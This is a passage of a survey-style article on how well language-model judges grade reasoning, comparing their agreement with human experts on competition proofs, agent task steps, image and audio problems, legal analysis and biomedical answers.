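- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots.

The scheme also caps a solution's score at 6 if it doesn't justify the reduction, at 5 if its last proof is flawed, and at 3 if it stops after the second item. Working through particular examples earns no points.

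Suppose a solution completes the first three items and gets half the credit for the fourth. The points add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, but the cap lowers the grade to 5. To give this grade, a judge has to match the solution's steps to the items, notice the flaw, and decide that it is more serious than a minor gap, which would deduct only one point. If the solution takes a different route, the judge must also decide which of its steps deserve the same credit as the listed ones.

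Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that most competition solutions get either 5 to 7 points, for being essentially correct, or 0 to 2.

The judge always receives the problem and the proof to be graded. Researchers may also provide a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. Without either, the judge has to work out what a complete proof requires before it can assess how much of that the submitted proof achieves.

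### What the extra material adds

Ma and colleagues compared all four arrangements on 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the marking schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with the bias in brackets.

| Judge | Problem alone | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
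|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

The marking scheme helps much more than the reference solution. Providing both instead of the marking scheme alone raised every judge's grades by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This reduced the error of o3, which had graded slightly too low, but increased the error of the other four.

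Judges given only the problem and the proof err mainly by overrating bad proofs. When the experts gave a proof 0 to 2 points, o3's grade was 1.7 points too high on average. Ma and colleagues think a judge without extra material struggles to tell how much progress a proof has made.

Marking schemes bring the judges' grades closer to the experts' partly because the experts used the same schemes. When the team gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its grades moved further from the experts' grades, even though the experts had been free to depart from their scheme. A new scheme written only for the judge will therefore probably improve agreement less than the table suggests.

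The team's final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median grade from five o3 runs with both kinds of material. Its grade is within one point of the expert's 78% of the time, while two experts' grades are within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro write its own marking scheme. The model groups known solutions to a problem by approach and picks the group closest to the solution it is grading. It then breaks that approach into its main ideas, divides seven points among them, and grades the solution.

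| Gemini 2.5 Pro's QWK with human grades | IMO and USAMO 2025 | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| With a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| With a reference and its own marking scheme (best version) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Averaging several runs of the simple grader didn't consistently help, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. On the first set, the simple grader was off by 2.32 points on average, compared with about 1.87 if every solution had been given the average grade.

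### Forty-eight solutions with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues reported much worse results. They created 48 solutions for grading by inserting errors into reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. The errors, mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems, were chosen to lower the score by a certain number of points. The judges received either both the reference solution and the marking scheme, or neither.

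No model reached the team's minimum QWK of 0.70, even with full help and a majority vote over 16 runs. The QWK between the two expert graders was 0.76. The best result without help was 0.53. The table shows averages over single runs for some of the 20 models.

| Judge | QWK with both | QWK with neither | Bias with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 | +0.5 |
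| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 |

Most judges graded too generously, some by several points. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B agreed less with the experts when given the reference solution and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to smaller models often failing to follow the reference and inventing content instead. But Kimi K2.5 is a large model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

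One of the three ways the team tried to improve the grades was to take the most common grade from 16 runs. This raised QWK by about 5% over a single run. The gain was small because the runs used a low temperature, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time.

Fine-tuning seemed to help more. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on flawed solutions that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with known target grades. The trained model's QWK was 0.35 with full help, up from 0.02 before training, but without help it rose only from 0.06 to 0.07. The training data included USAMO 2025 problems, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. The team ran both versions without a reasoning phase. In the main test, where the untrained model could reason, it scored 0.31 with full help, so reasoning may bring most of the same benefit.

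The third approach borrows from multi-armed bandit algorithms, which divide a limited number of tries among options whose pay-offs are unknown. In MABGrader, each grade from 0 to 7 is an option:

1. The model writes a justification for every possible grade.
2. Acting as a referee, the same model rates one justification at a time for fairness, from 1 to 5.
3. The algorithm picks the next justification by adding a bonus to each grade's average rating. The bonus is larger for grades that the referee has rated less often.

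The algorithm tries every grade once, then uses most of its remaining rounds on the plausible ones. Compared with a 16-run vote using ProofGrader's prompt, it raised QWK from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models in this comparison, stayed at 0.66.

Small differences between these results could be due to chance. An ordinary correlation of 0.7 measured on 48 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, and the uncertainty for QWK should be similar. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.66 is therefore not clearly below the experts' 0.76. Most of the other models are too far below the experts for sampling error to explain the gap.

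### Ranking models is easier than grading one proof

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. They compared it with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models to 60 problems. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on the easier half and 0.93 on the harder half. For 170 of the team's internal systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

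These correlations compare each model's average grade, not the grades of individual proofs. For individual proofs, the team's confusion matrix counts how often each human grade was paired with each automatic grade. The most common disagreement was between "incorrect" (0 points) and "partial" (1 point in the grader's scheme).

The same team also tested judges on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs, without giving them a reference solution or guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 44.3% of the proofs in the correct category out of four, and o3 did best of the five models, at 54.0%. The categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would get about 25% right. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the lack of a reference solution and guidelines, and to averaging, which smooths out errors in individual grades.

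An invented example shows how averaging does this. Three models each write four proofs:

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, humans | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Model A, judge | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Model B, humans | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Model B, judge | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Model C, humans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model C, judge | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

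The judge gives the same grade as the human on only 2 of the 12 proofs and is off by 1.2 points on average. But its average grade for every model is exactly half a point too high, so it ranks the models correctly and the correlation between the averages is 1. A correct ranking doesn't make the individual grades reliable, since a proof can still get 2 instead of 0.

Real benchmarks average over more proofs. If a judge's errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average error over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of 2 / √30 = 0.37 points, about 5% of the scale. This is small enough to separate a model that scores 20% from one that scores 60%, but not GPT-5 from o3, which human experts gave 20.0% and 20.5% on Luong and colleagues' harder problems. The correlation of 0.93 is also partly due to an outlier, since Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on those problems while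 most of the other models scored below 25%. Such an outlier tends to raise a Pearson correlation.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points but underrated o3's by 0.09, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. A bias like that could reverse the ranking of two models with similar ability.

Newer judges show the same pattern. MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions, had three models from 2026 grade solutions to USAMO 2026, and people then reviewed the grades. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports these scores, as percentages of the available points:

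| Solutions by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

All three judges rank the models correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro overrates Claude's solutions by 19 percentage points, or about 1.3 points per solution. This shrinks the gap between the best and worst model from 48 percentage points to 29. A generous judge helps weak models most because nearly perfect solutions leave little room for overrating.

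GPT-5.4, which Ospanov and colleagues didn't test, matches the reviewed totals almost exactly, so the best judges of 2026 may grade better than that study's results suggest. However, the MathArena reviewers checked existing grades instead of grading from scratch, which probably biased their decisions towards those grades. Errors that cancel out could also make the totals match, although the automatic and final grades were the same for almost all individual solutions.

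### Pass or fail

Deciding whether a proof is essentially complete is easier than scoring an incomplete one. Mahdavi and colleagues found that even their simplest grader separated solutions worth 6 or 7 points from the rest quite well. Most of its errors were inflated grades for solutions worth 0 to 4.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges' pass/fail decisions on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, with 6 points as the pass mark. The judges received a reference solution but no marking scheme.

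| Judge | Pass/fail agreement | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation with human grades | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – | $0 |

The two cheap open-weight judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120B, did as well as the expensive ones at deciding whether a proof passes. The sample is large enough to make it unlikely that either is more than five points worse than Opus, but too small to say which judge is best. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook gpt-oss-120B, by 87.3% to 84.2%. The expensive judges kept a lead in rank correlation, which also depends on how well a judge orders the failing proofs.

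Requiring several judges to agree makes a pass more trustworthy. When gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, all passed a proof, humans had also passed it 85.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% when at least two of the three passed it. However, requiring all three to agree identified 78% of the proofs that humans passed, while requiring at least two identified 91%.

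Without a reference solution, smaller models judge proofs less reliably than larger ones. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave judges only the problem and the proof. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often, by about 13 percentage points on average, and were less likely to give the same verdict when asked again. They sometimes copied the faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing justification themselves without counting it as a gap.

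To counter this, the team ran each small model 12 times with eight different prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight runs accepted it. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The team also found a prompt that uses the tendency to fill gaps by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial.

Grayzel suggests that cheap judges catch up with expensive ones when a reference solution supplies some of the reasoning they would otherwise have to do. This is plausible, but Naik and colleagues used a different mix of models, a different statistic and, on most of the proofs, a pass mark of 7. Running the same judges on the same proofs with and without the reference would test this better.

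The best prompt also depends on the judge. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025; not the RefGrader team) tested the small model Qwen3-30B. With a general prompt, only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A strict prompt requiring step-by-step checking raised this to 58%, but the model then accepted only 87% of correct proofs, down from almost 100%. But when Naik and colleagues gave a version of the strict prompt to GPT-5.2, its balanced accuracy fell by 27 points, because it rejected too many correct proofs.

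### Why planted errors may be harder

Pass/fail agreement can also come from clues unrelated to the argument. In the study that tested Qwen3-30B, a rule based on such clues was right 65% of the time on one set of model-written proofs, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts the others only if they contain a line of three hyphens. It works because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens.

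Planted errors remove many of these clues, since good and bad solutions start from the same text. But they also make a flawed solution look very much like the reference. GPT-5 and GPT-4o took part in both Ma and colleagues' test, with natural errors, and Ospanov and colleagues' test, with planted ones. Their mean absolute errors, in points, were:

| Judge and type of error | With neither | With both | Change |
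|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, natural | 1.71 | 1.06 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5, planted | 1.66 | 1.51 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o, natural | 3.00 | 2.20 | −0.80 |
| GPT-4o, planted | 2.14 | 3.10 | +0.96 |

Without help, neither judge did worse on proofs with planted errors than on natural proofs. Both did worse when given the reference solution and marking scheme, which greatly reduced their grading errors on natural proofs but increased GPT-4o's on proofs with planted errors. The likely reason is that a judge comparing such a proof with the reference solution finds a match almost everywhere and gives credit for it. This would also explain why several models in Ospanov and colleagues' test graded so generously with full help. However, the two tests used different prompts, problems and mixes of grades, any of which could contribute.

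Resemblance can mislead a judge on natural proofs too. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes overrated solutions that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme but made false central claims. A judge can also underrate a solution. In one of Luong and colleagues' examples, a model solved a geometry problem by a new route but left a condition out of its main lemma. The human grader considered this easy to repair and gave the solution 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong.

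## Judging reasoning in law, science, images, sound and agent tasks

A judge can usually check a step of mathematics from the text alone, but in other subjects it may have to interpret a graph, a recording or search results, or apply a statute. The studies below define steps differently and use different statistics, so a higher figure in one subject doesn't mean that judges are better at it.

### Agent tasks

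An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, and reading what they return. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, which included web research and customer service. A step is one message from the agent, along with any tool call in it. Each of the 8,509 steps has one of three labels:

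- +1: the step is correct and clearly advances the task.
- 0: the step is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- −1: the step is wrong or harmful. The agent may have misread a result, broken a rule or repeated a failed action without changing anything.

Steps that depend on an error also get −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

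Two annotators with computer science degrees labelled each run separately, agreed on 89.1% of the steps (kappa 0.77) and settled the rest by discussion. However, they had seen labels suggested by three language models. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias, but either effect could explain the lower agreement.

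The team then tested 20 prompted judges, including these:

| Judge | Steps given the experts' label | First error correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The fairest human comparison is with the second group of annotators, who, like the judges, worked without suggestions. Gemini scored 81.6%, close to their 84.1%, but the weaker judges did much worse. Based on the averages for each set of tasks, about 63% of all steps are correct, so a judge that called every step correct would beat Llama.

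Judges overlooked small factual errors and rule violations in long messages, repeated failed actions, and subtle mistakes in tool calls. They also rejected some correct steps by imposing rules that didn't exist. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy on steps fell by 4 to 13 points and their accuracy on first errors fell by 11 to 22 points.

Reinforcement learning on 800 of the runs raised a model's accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. But each task has five runs, so the model may have trained on other attempts at the test tasks, unless the team kept all runs of a task in the same set.

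### Why neutral actions are hard to label

Suppose an agent looks for a hotel's phone number and the page fails to load. That attempt is neutral. Opening the same address again could be a sensible retry after a temporary fault or a pointless repetition, which counts as wrong. Both look the same, so the judge has to decide whether the agent had a reason to expect a different result.

Fan and colleagues point out that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found. Their prompt makes such steps harder to judge because it tells judges to avoid hindsight, but also lets them call a false statement neutral if nothing later relies on it. A judge can't apply the second rule without looking ahead.

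The team found that the best closed and open judges both often labelled neutral steps as correct and overused the "correct" label in general, much like the lenient judges in mathematics. But only about 5% of the steps are neutral. Even if Gemini had mislabelled all of them, they would account for only about 5 of the 18 points it lost, so most of its disagreements with the experts concern steps that the experts considered clearly right or wrong.

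### Images: misreading and bad inference

A solver can misread a graph and then reason correctly from the wrong number. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges notice such errors, using 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, many with images. A language model split the solutions into steps. Six people with at least undergraduate-level expertise then labelled each step, using a reference solution, and recorded the type of any error. The judge models received the correct final answer but no worked solution.

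| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | Reasoning errors identified by type | Visual errors identified by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 85.1% | 52.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prompted | 77.9% | 40.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 72.5% | 40.7% | 26.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 25.6% | 8.2% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained | 84.5% | 54.0% | 31.0% |

All of these judges identified reasoning errors much better than visual ones. However, a judge gets no credit in the last column if it rejects a step that misreads a graph but labels the mistake a reasoning error. The figures are therefore only suggestive evidence that judges overlook visual errors more often.

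Only 21.6% of the steps are wrong, so a judge that accepted every step would have a step accuracy of about 78%. Of the prompted judges, only GPT-4o clearly beat that.

Training seems to have closed the gap between small models and GPT-4o, but part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 11.5% before training and 81.3% after. Rejecting every step would have scored about 22%, so many of its answers before training were probably unusable.

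*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of visual evidence more directly. It used VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to questions with images, in which people labelled each step correct or incorrect. Misread images cause most of the errors. In one example, a trained PRM approved a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that wasn't in the picture.

The team's method checks what a solution claims to see:

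1. The solver lists the visual fact that each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2".
2. A separate model extracts lengths, angles and relations from the image.
3. A program scores how well the extracted facts support each claim, from 0 to 1, and combines the scores into a reliability value.
4. It multiplies the judge's score for each step that relies on the image by a factor between 0 and 1, which is larger when reliability is high.

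The reliability value is roughly the geometric mean of the support scores, so one poorly supported claim lowers it a lot. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give 0.34, while their ordinary average is 0.62.

The results below are macro-F1 scores, which average the ordinary F1 for correct steps and the ordinary F1 for wrong ones.

| Evaluator | Without extracted facts | With the full method |
|---|---|---|
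| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, prompted | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| VisualPRM-8B, trained | 62.0 | – |
| EVPV-PRM (7B), trained | 62.1 | 67.5 |

The team's own evaluator, EVPV-PRM, matched Gemini only when it had the extracted facts, while Gemini did well without them. When the team removed the image, EVPV-PRM's score fell to 54.9 with the facts and 48.2 without them, which is about chance level.

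Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to both the extracted facts and the reliability factor. But a prompted judge's verdict is either +1 or −1, and multiplying it by a positive factor can't change its sign. If the cutoff is zero, as it is for the PRMs, the factor can't change a verdict. The gain more likely came from including the extracted facts in the judges' prompt.

### Sound

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares perception and inference in more detail. Six models answered questions about speech, music and other sounds. A language model split their 3,872 solutions into 23,497 steps. Two more models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, labelled every step and gave each wrong step one of six error types.

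Human reviewers checked the solutions on which the two models disagreed, but only 200 of those on which the models agreed. The reviewers agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions in those 200 solutions, but these were probably the easier cases. The unchecked solutions could still contain mistakes that both models made.

The judges received the recording and marked each step as correct or wrong. They didn't have to identify the error type, so this test measures detection more directly than ProJudge does. Each score combines how well a judge catches one type of error with how well it accepts correct steps. Random labels score about 44 for every error type.

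| Type of error | Gemini 3 Flash | Step-Audio-R1 | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sound is present | 76.2 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 51.0 |
| Spoken words and their meaning | 69.0 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Order and timing | 72.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| Qualities such as pitch or emotion | 71.9 | 67.4 | 60.0 | 42.9 |
| Tying evidence to the question | 78.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.5 |
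| Inference from correct observations | 76.8 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 55.0 |

The first four rows cover errors of perception. Judges are slightly worse at catching these than bad inferences, scoring 2 to 5 points lower on average, depending on the judge. Errors in tying evidence to the question are the easiest to catch, especially for Gemma, a weak judge. A judge can probably notice many of these from the text alone, for instance when a solution describes one speaker and then draws a conclusion about another. Running the judges without the recordings would test this.

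All of these scores come from prompts with worked examples. Adding the examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score from 64.3 to 67.9 and Gemma-4-E4B's from 38.1 to 50.5, but lowered the older Qwen2-Audio-7B's from 43.5 to 34.5. Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the best open judges, were worse at judging their own solutions than those of other models.

### Law

Studies of legal reasoning rarely divide an answer into small steps. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the Greek bar exams. In one, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate must say who is liable. The assistant is liable for negligence and the dermatologist is liable as the assistant's employer, each under a different article of the civil code.

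Two licensed lawyers scored five models' answers to 87 questions from 1 to 10 on each of three criteria: use of the facts, articles cited and analysis. The model judges saw the reference answer and gave the same three scores. Some also received a span-based marking guide, in which lawyers had highlighted the parts of the reference answer that matter for each score and marked the essential words. Unlike the marking schemes for proofs, this guide has no point values for individual parts.

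The team measured whether LLM judges and lawyers were equally confident about which models were better. Their statistic, soft pairwise accuracy, is 1 minus the average of |p_h − p_m| over all pairs of models, where p_h is the p-value for one model being better than the other based on the lawyers' scores, and p_m is the same p-value based on the judge's scores. If p_h is 0.02 and p_m is 0.30, that pair counts as 0.72. A judge with no preference between any two models would have a p-value of 0.5 for every pair and would score at least 0.5.

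| Judge | Plain prompt | With marking guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The guide helped five of the seven judges tested, two of them only slightly. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) say that judges align with experts only when they have such a guide. This claim is too strong, because Gemma with the plain prompt did better than Gemini with the guide. Like the average grades for proofs, these figures concern comparisons between models, not scores for single answers.

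Raina and colleagues study freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They treat each of the four questions the Court asks as a step: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of 22 cases. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the Court's reasoning, recorded whether each step was present, and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same.

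The judges matched the students on 96% to 98% of the yes/no labels, but always answering "yes" would have done as well, because the students marked about 98% of the steps as present. For comprehensiveness, the judges' Spearman correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 (Claude), 0.24 (DeepSeek) and 0.33 (GPT-5.5). The judges agreed with each other more (alpha 0.41) than the students did (alpha 0.09). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

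However, the students' low agreement also limits how well any judge could match them. If k raters have an agreement of α, one more rater of the same kind should correlate with their average at about:

√k × α / √(1 + (k − 1)α)

With three students and an alpha of 0.09, this gives 0.14, so a fourth student might have done no better than the judges. The estimate is rough, because alpha also falls when one rater is stricter than another, which doesn't affect a correlation. The correlation between each student's ratings and the average of the other two would be a better comparison. Without it, the study is stronger evidence that the ratings are unreliable than that the judges are worse than students.

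The judges and students also disagreed about where the reasoning was weakest. The students found the most serious problems in the fourth step, where the Court balances the restriction against the right. The judges rated this step too highly by comparison. In one case, a Turkish prison had restricted printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages, but GPT-5.4 missed this practical consideration.

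Another legal study, *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), is more favourable to model judges. It found that their assessments of model-written steps closely matched those of legal experts. But models did worse than people at annotating complex legal reasoning.

### Biomedicine

*Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 biomedical study by de Oliveira and colleagues (unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name), had a judge pick the better of two versions of an answer, so guessing would be right half the time. A program altered answers from existing medical datasets and calculated which version was closer to the correct one. The study uses no human labels for steps, and the closest thing to a step is one part of an answer, such as a patient's weight in a formula for kidney function.

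The team tested three commercial models as prompted judges and trained Llama-3.1-8B partly on judgments by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often the majority of three verdicts was right.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Claude Opus 4.6, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of clinical trials | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| Clinical calculations | 65% | 75% | 79% |
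| Exam questions (MedBullets) | 69% | 73% | 94% |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 79% | 78% | 96% |
| Research questions (PubMedQA) | 79% | 84% | 84% |

The judges' errors were mostly on pairs with small differences. On the first two tasks, Opus judged about 95% of the easiest pairs correctly but only 72% of the hardest. In one pair, the wrong version used a weight of 52.7 kg instead of 52.35 kg, which changed the result from 35.33 to 35.57.

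A clinician might not care about some of these differences. In another pair, the program ranked one list of trial details higher because it contained "Turbuhaler", the name of an inhaler, where the other had "Turbuhaler device". A judge that loses points on such a pair hasn't necessarily made a medical mistake, so experts would need to review the hardest pairs to find out how many contain differences that matter.

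### Possible reasons for the differences

One possible reason is that judges lack specialist knowledge. The biomedical results support this, since training brought Llama level with Opus at extracting details from a text it could read, but left it about 20 points behind on exam questions, which depend much more on medical knowledge. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated the sentencing factors a model had extracted from 200 Chinese legal cases, and Qwen3-32B's ratings tracked theirs better than GPT-4o's did. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have seen less Chinese legal text in training. Giving GPT-4o the relevant law would test this explanation.

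Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the judges' errors. In ProJudge, most judges were more accurate in biology and chemistry, which rely more on facts, than in mathematics and physics. One judge scored 84.1% in biology and 77.1% in physics. Part of this gap arises because more steps are labelled correct in biology, so a judge that accepted every step would score about 80% there and 78% in physics.

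The evidence that judges err because they lack information is more direct, because researchers changed what the judge could see. Removing the image sharply lowered EVPV-PRM's score, and supplying facts extracted from the image raised Qwen3-VL-235B's by seven points. But extracted facts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.5 points, so poor access to the image probably explains few of its errors, unless those facts were unreliable. Access also mattered when models labelled court opinions in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026). The human annotators had read each opinion with the dissent, and every model agreed with them more when it also saw both.

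The effect of subjective criteria is harder to test, because the same judges must rate the same texts on different criteria. Raina and colleagues did this with three judges. Alpha was 0.41 for comprehensiveness, which the judges could assess against the Court's reasoning, but only 0.08 for conciseness, where each had to decide how long was too long. On average, DeepSeek rated conciseness almost a point higher than Claude did. But the judges' correlations with the students were similarly low for both criteria, so vague criteria may explain disagreement among judges better than disagreement between judges and people. Vague criteria may also have contributed to GPT-4's weaker agreement with humans on Cosmos QA.

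Legal reasoning may be easier to judge when the question is narrower. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven Korean lawyers checked whether a model's reasoning covered a particular legal issue and reached the right conclusion on it. They worked in two groups that couldn't confer, so the agreement between the groups provides a human benchmark for model judges on the same 300 issues.

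Disagreement among experts may explain much of the remaining mismatch between the best judges and human labels. In AgentProcessBench, new annotators matched the existing labels only slightly more often than Gemini 3 Flash did, and the law students could hardly predict one another's ratings. Expert disagreement can't explain why weaker judges do so much worse on the same labels. In the legal philosophy study, models were also less certain when the three human annotators disagreed.

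## Checking a judge on new data

A judge that agrees with experts on one benchmark may do worse with new problems, new solvers or a new prompt, so researchers who rely on a judge often compare it with a few human labels of their own. Three papers made this comparison. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score solutions by nine small open models. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain chess moves and used judges to rate the explanations.

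| | Pathak and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-20b | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Sample | 500 solutions, four scores each | 664 checklist items from 100 solutions | 50 explanations, four scores each |
| Human labels | Ten annotators, one per solution | Two of the authors | One annotator |
| Result | 78% within one point, Spearman 0.73 | 89.3% agreement, kappa 0.76; same step 80.7% of the time | Spearman 0.69 to 0.89 |

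### Ten annotators without overlap

Pathak and colleagues' judge scored each solution from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Annotators used the same scales, without seeing the judge's scores, on a sample covering all nine models and all six benchmarks. This is fair evidence that the judge can tell good solutions from bad ones across this mix of models and benchmarks.

The 78% is less impressive than it seems, because two raters who pick scores from 1 to 5 at random are within one point of each other 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 is better evidence, but the average reasoning scores of the models being judged ranged from 26 to 89 out of 100, so a judge could get a fair correlation just by separating weak models from strong ones. The judge and the annotators also saw the correct answer, so both could mark down solutions that missed it.

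The team's main finding is about solutions that reach the right answer through poor reasoning, so computing the correlation only on solutions with right answers would have been a more relevant test.

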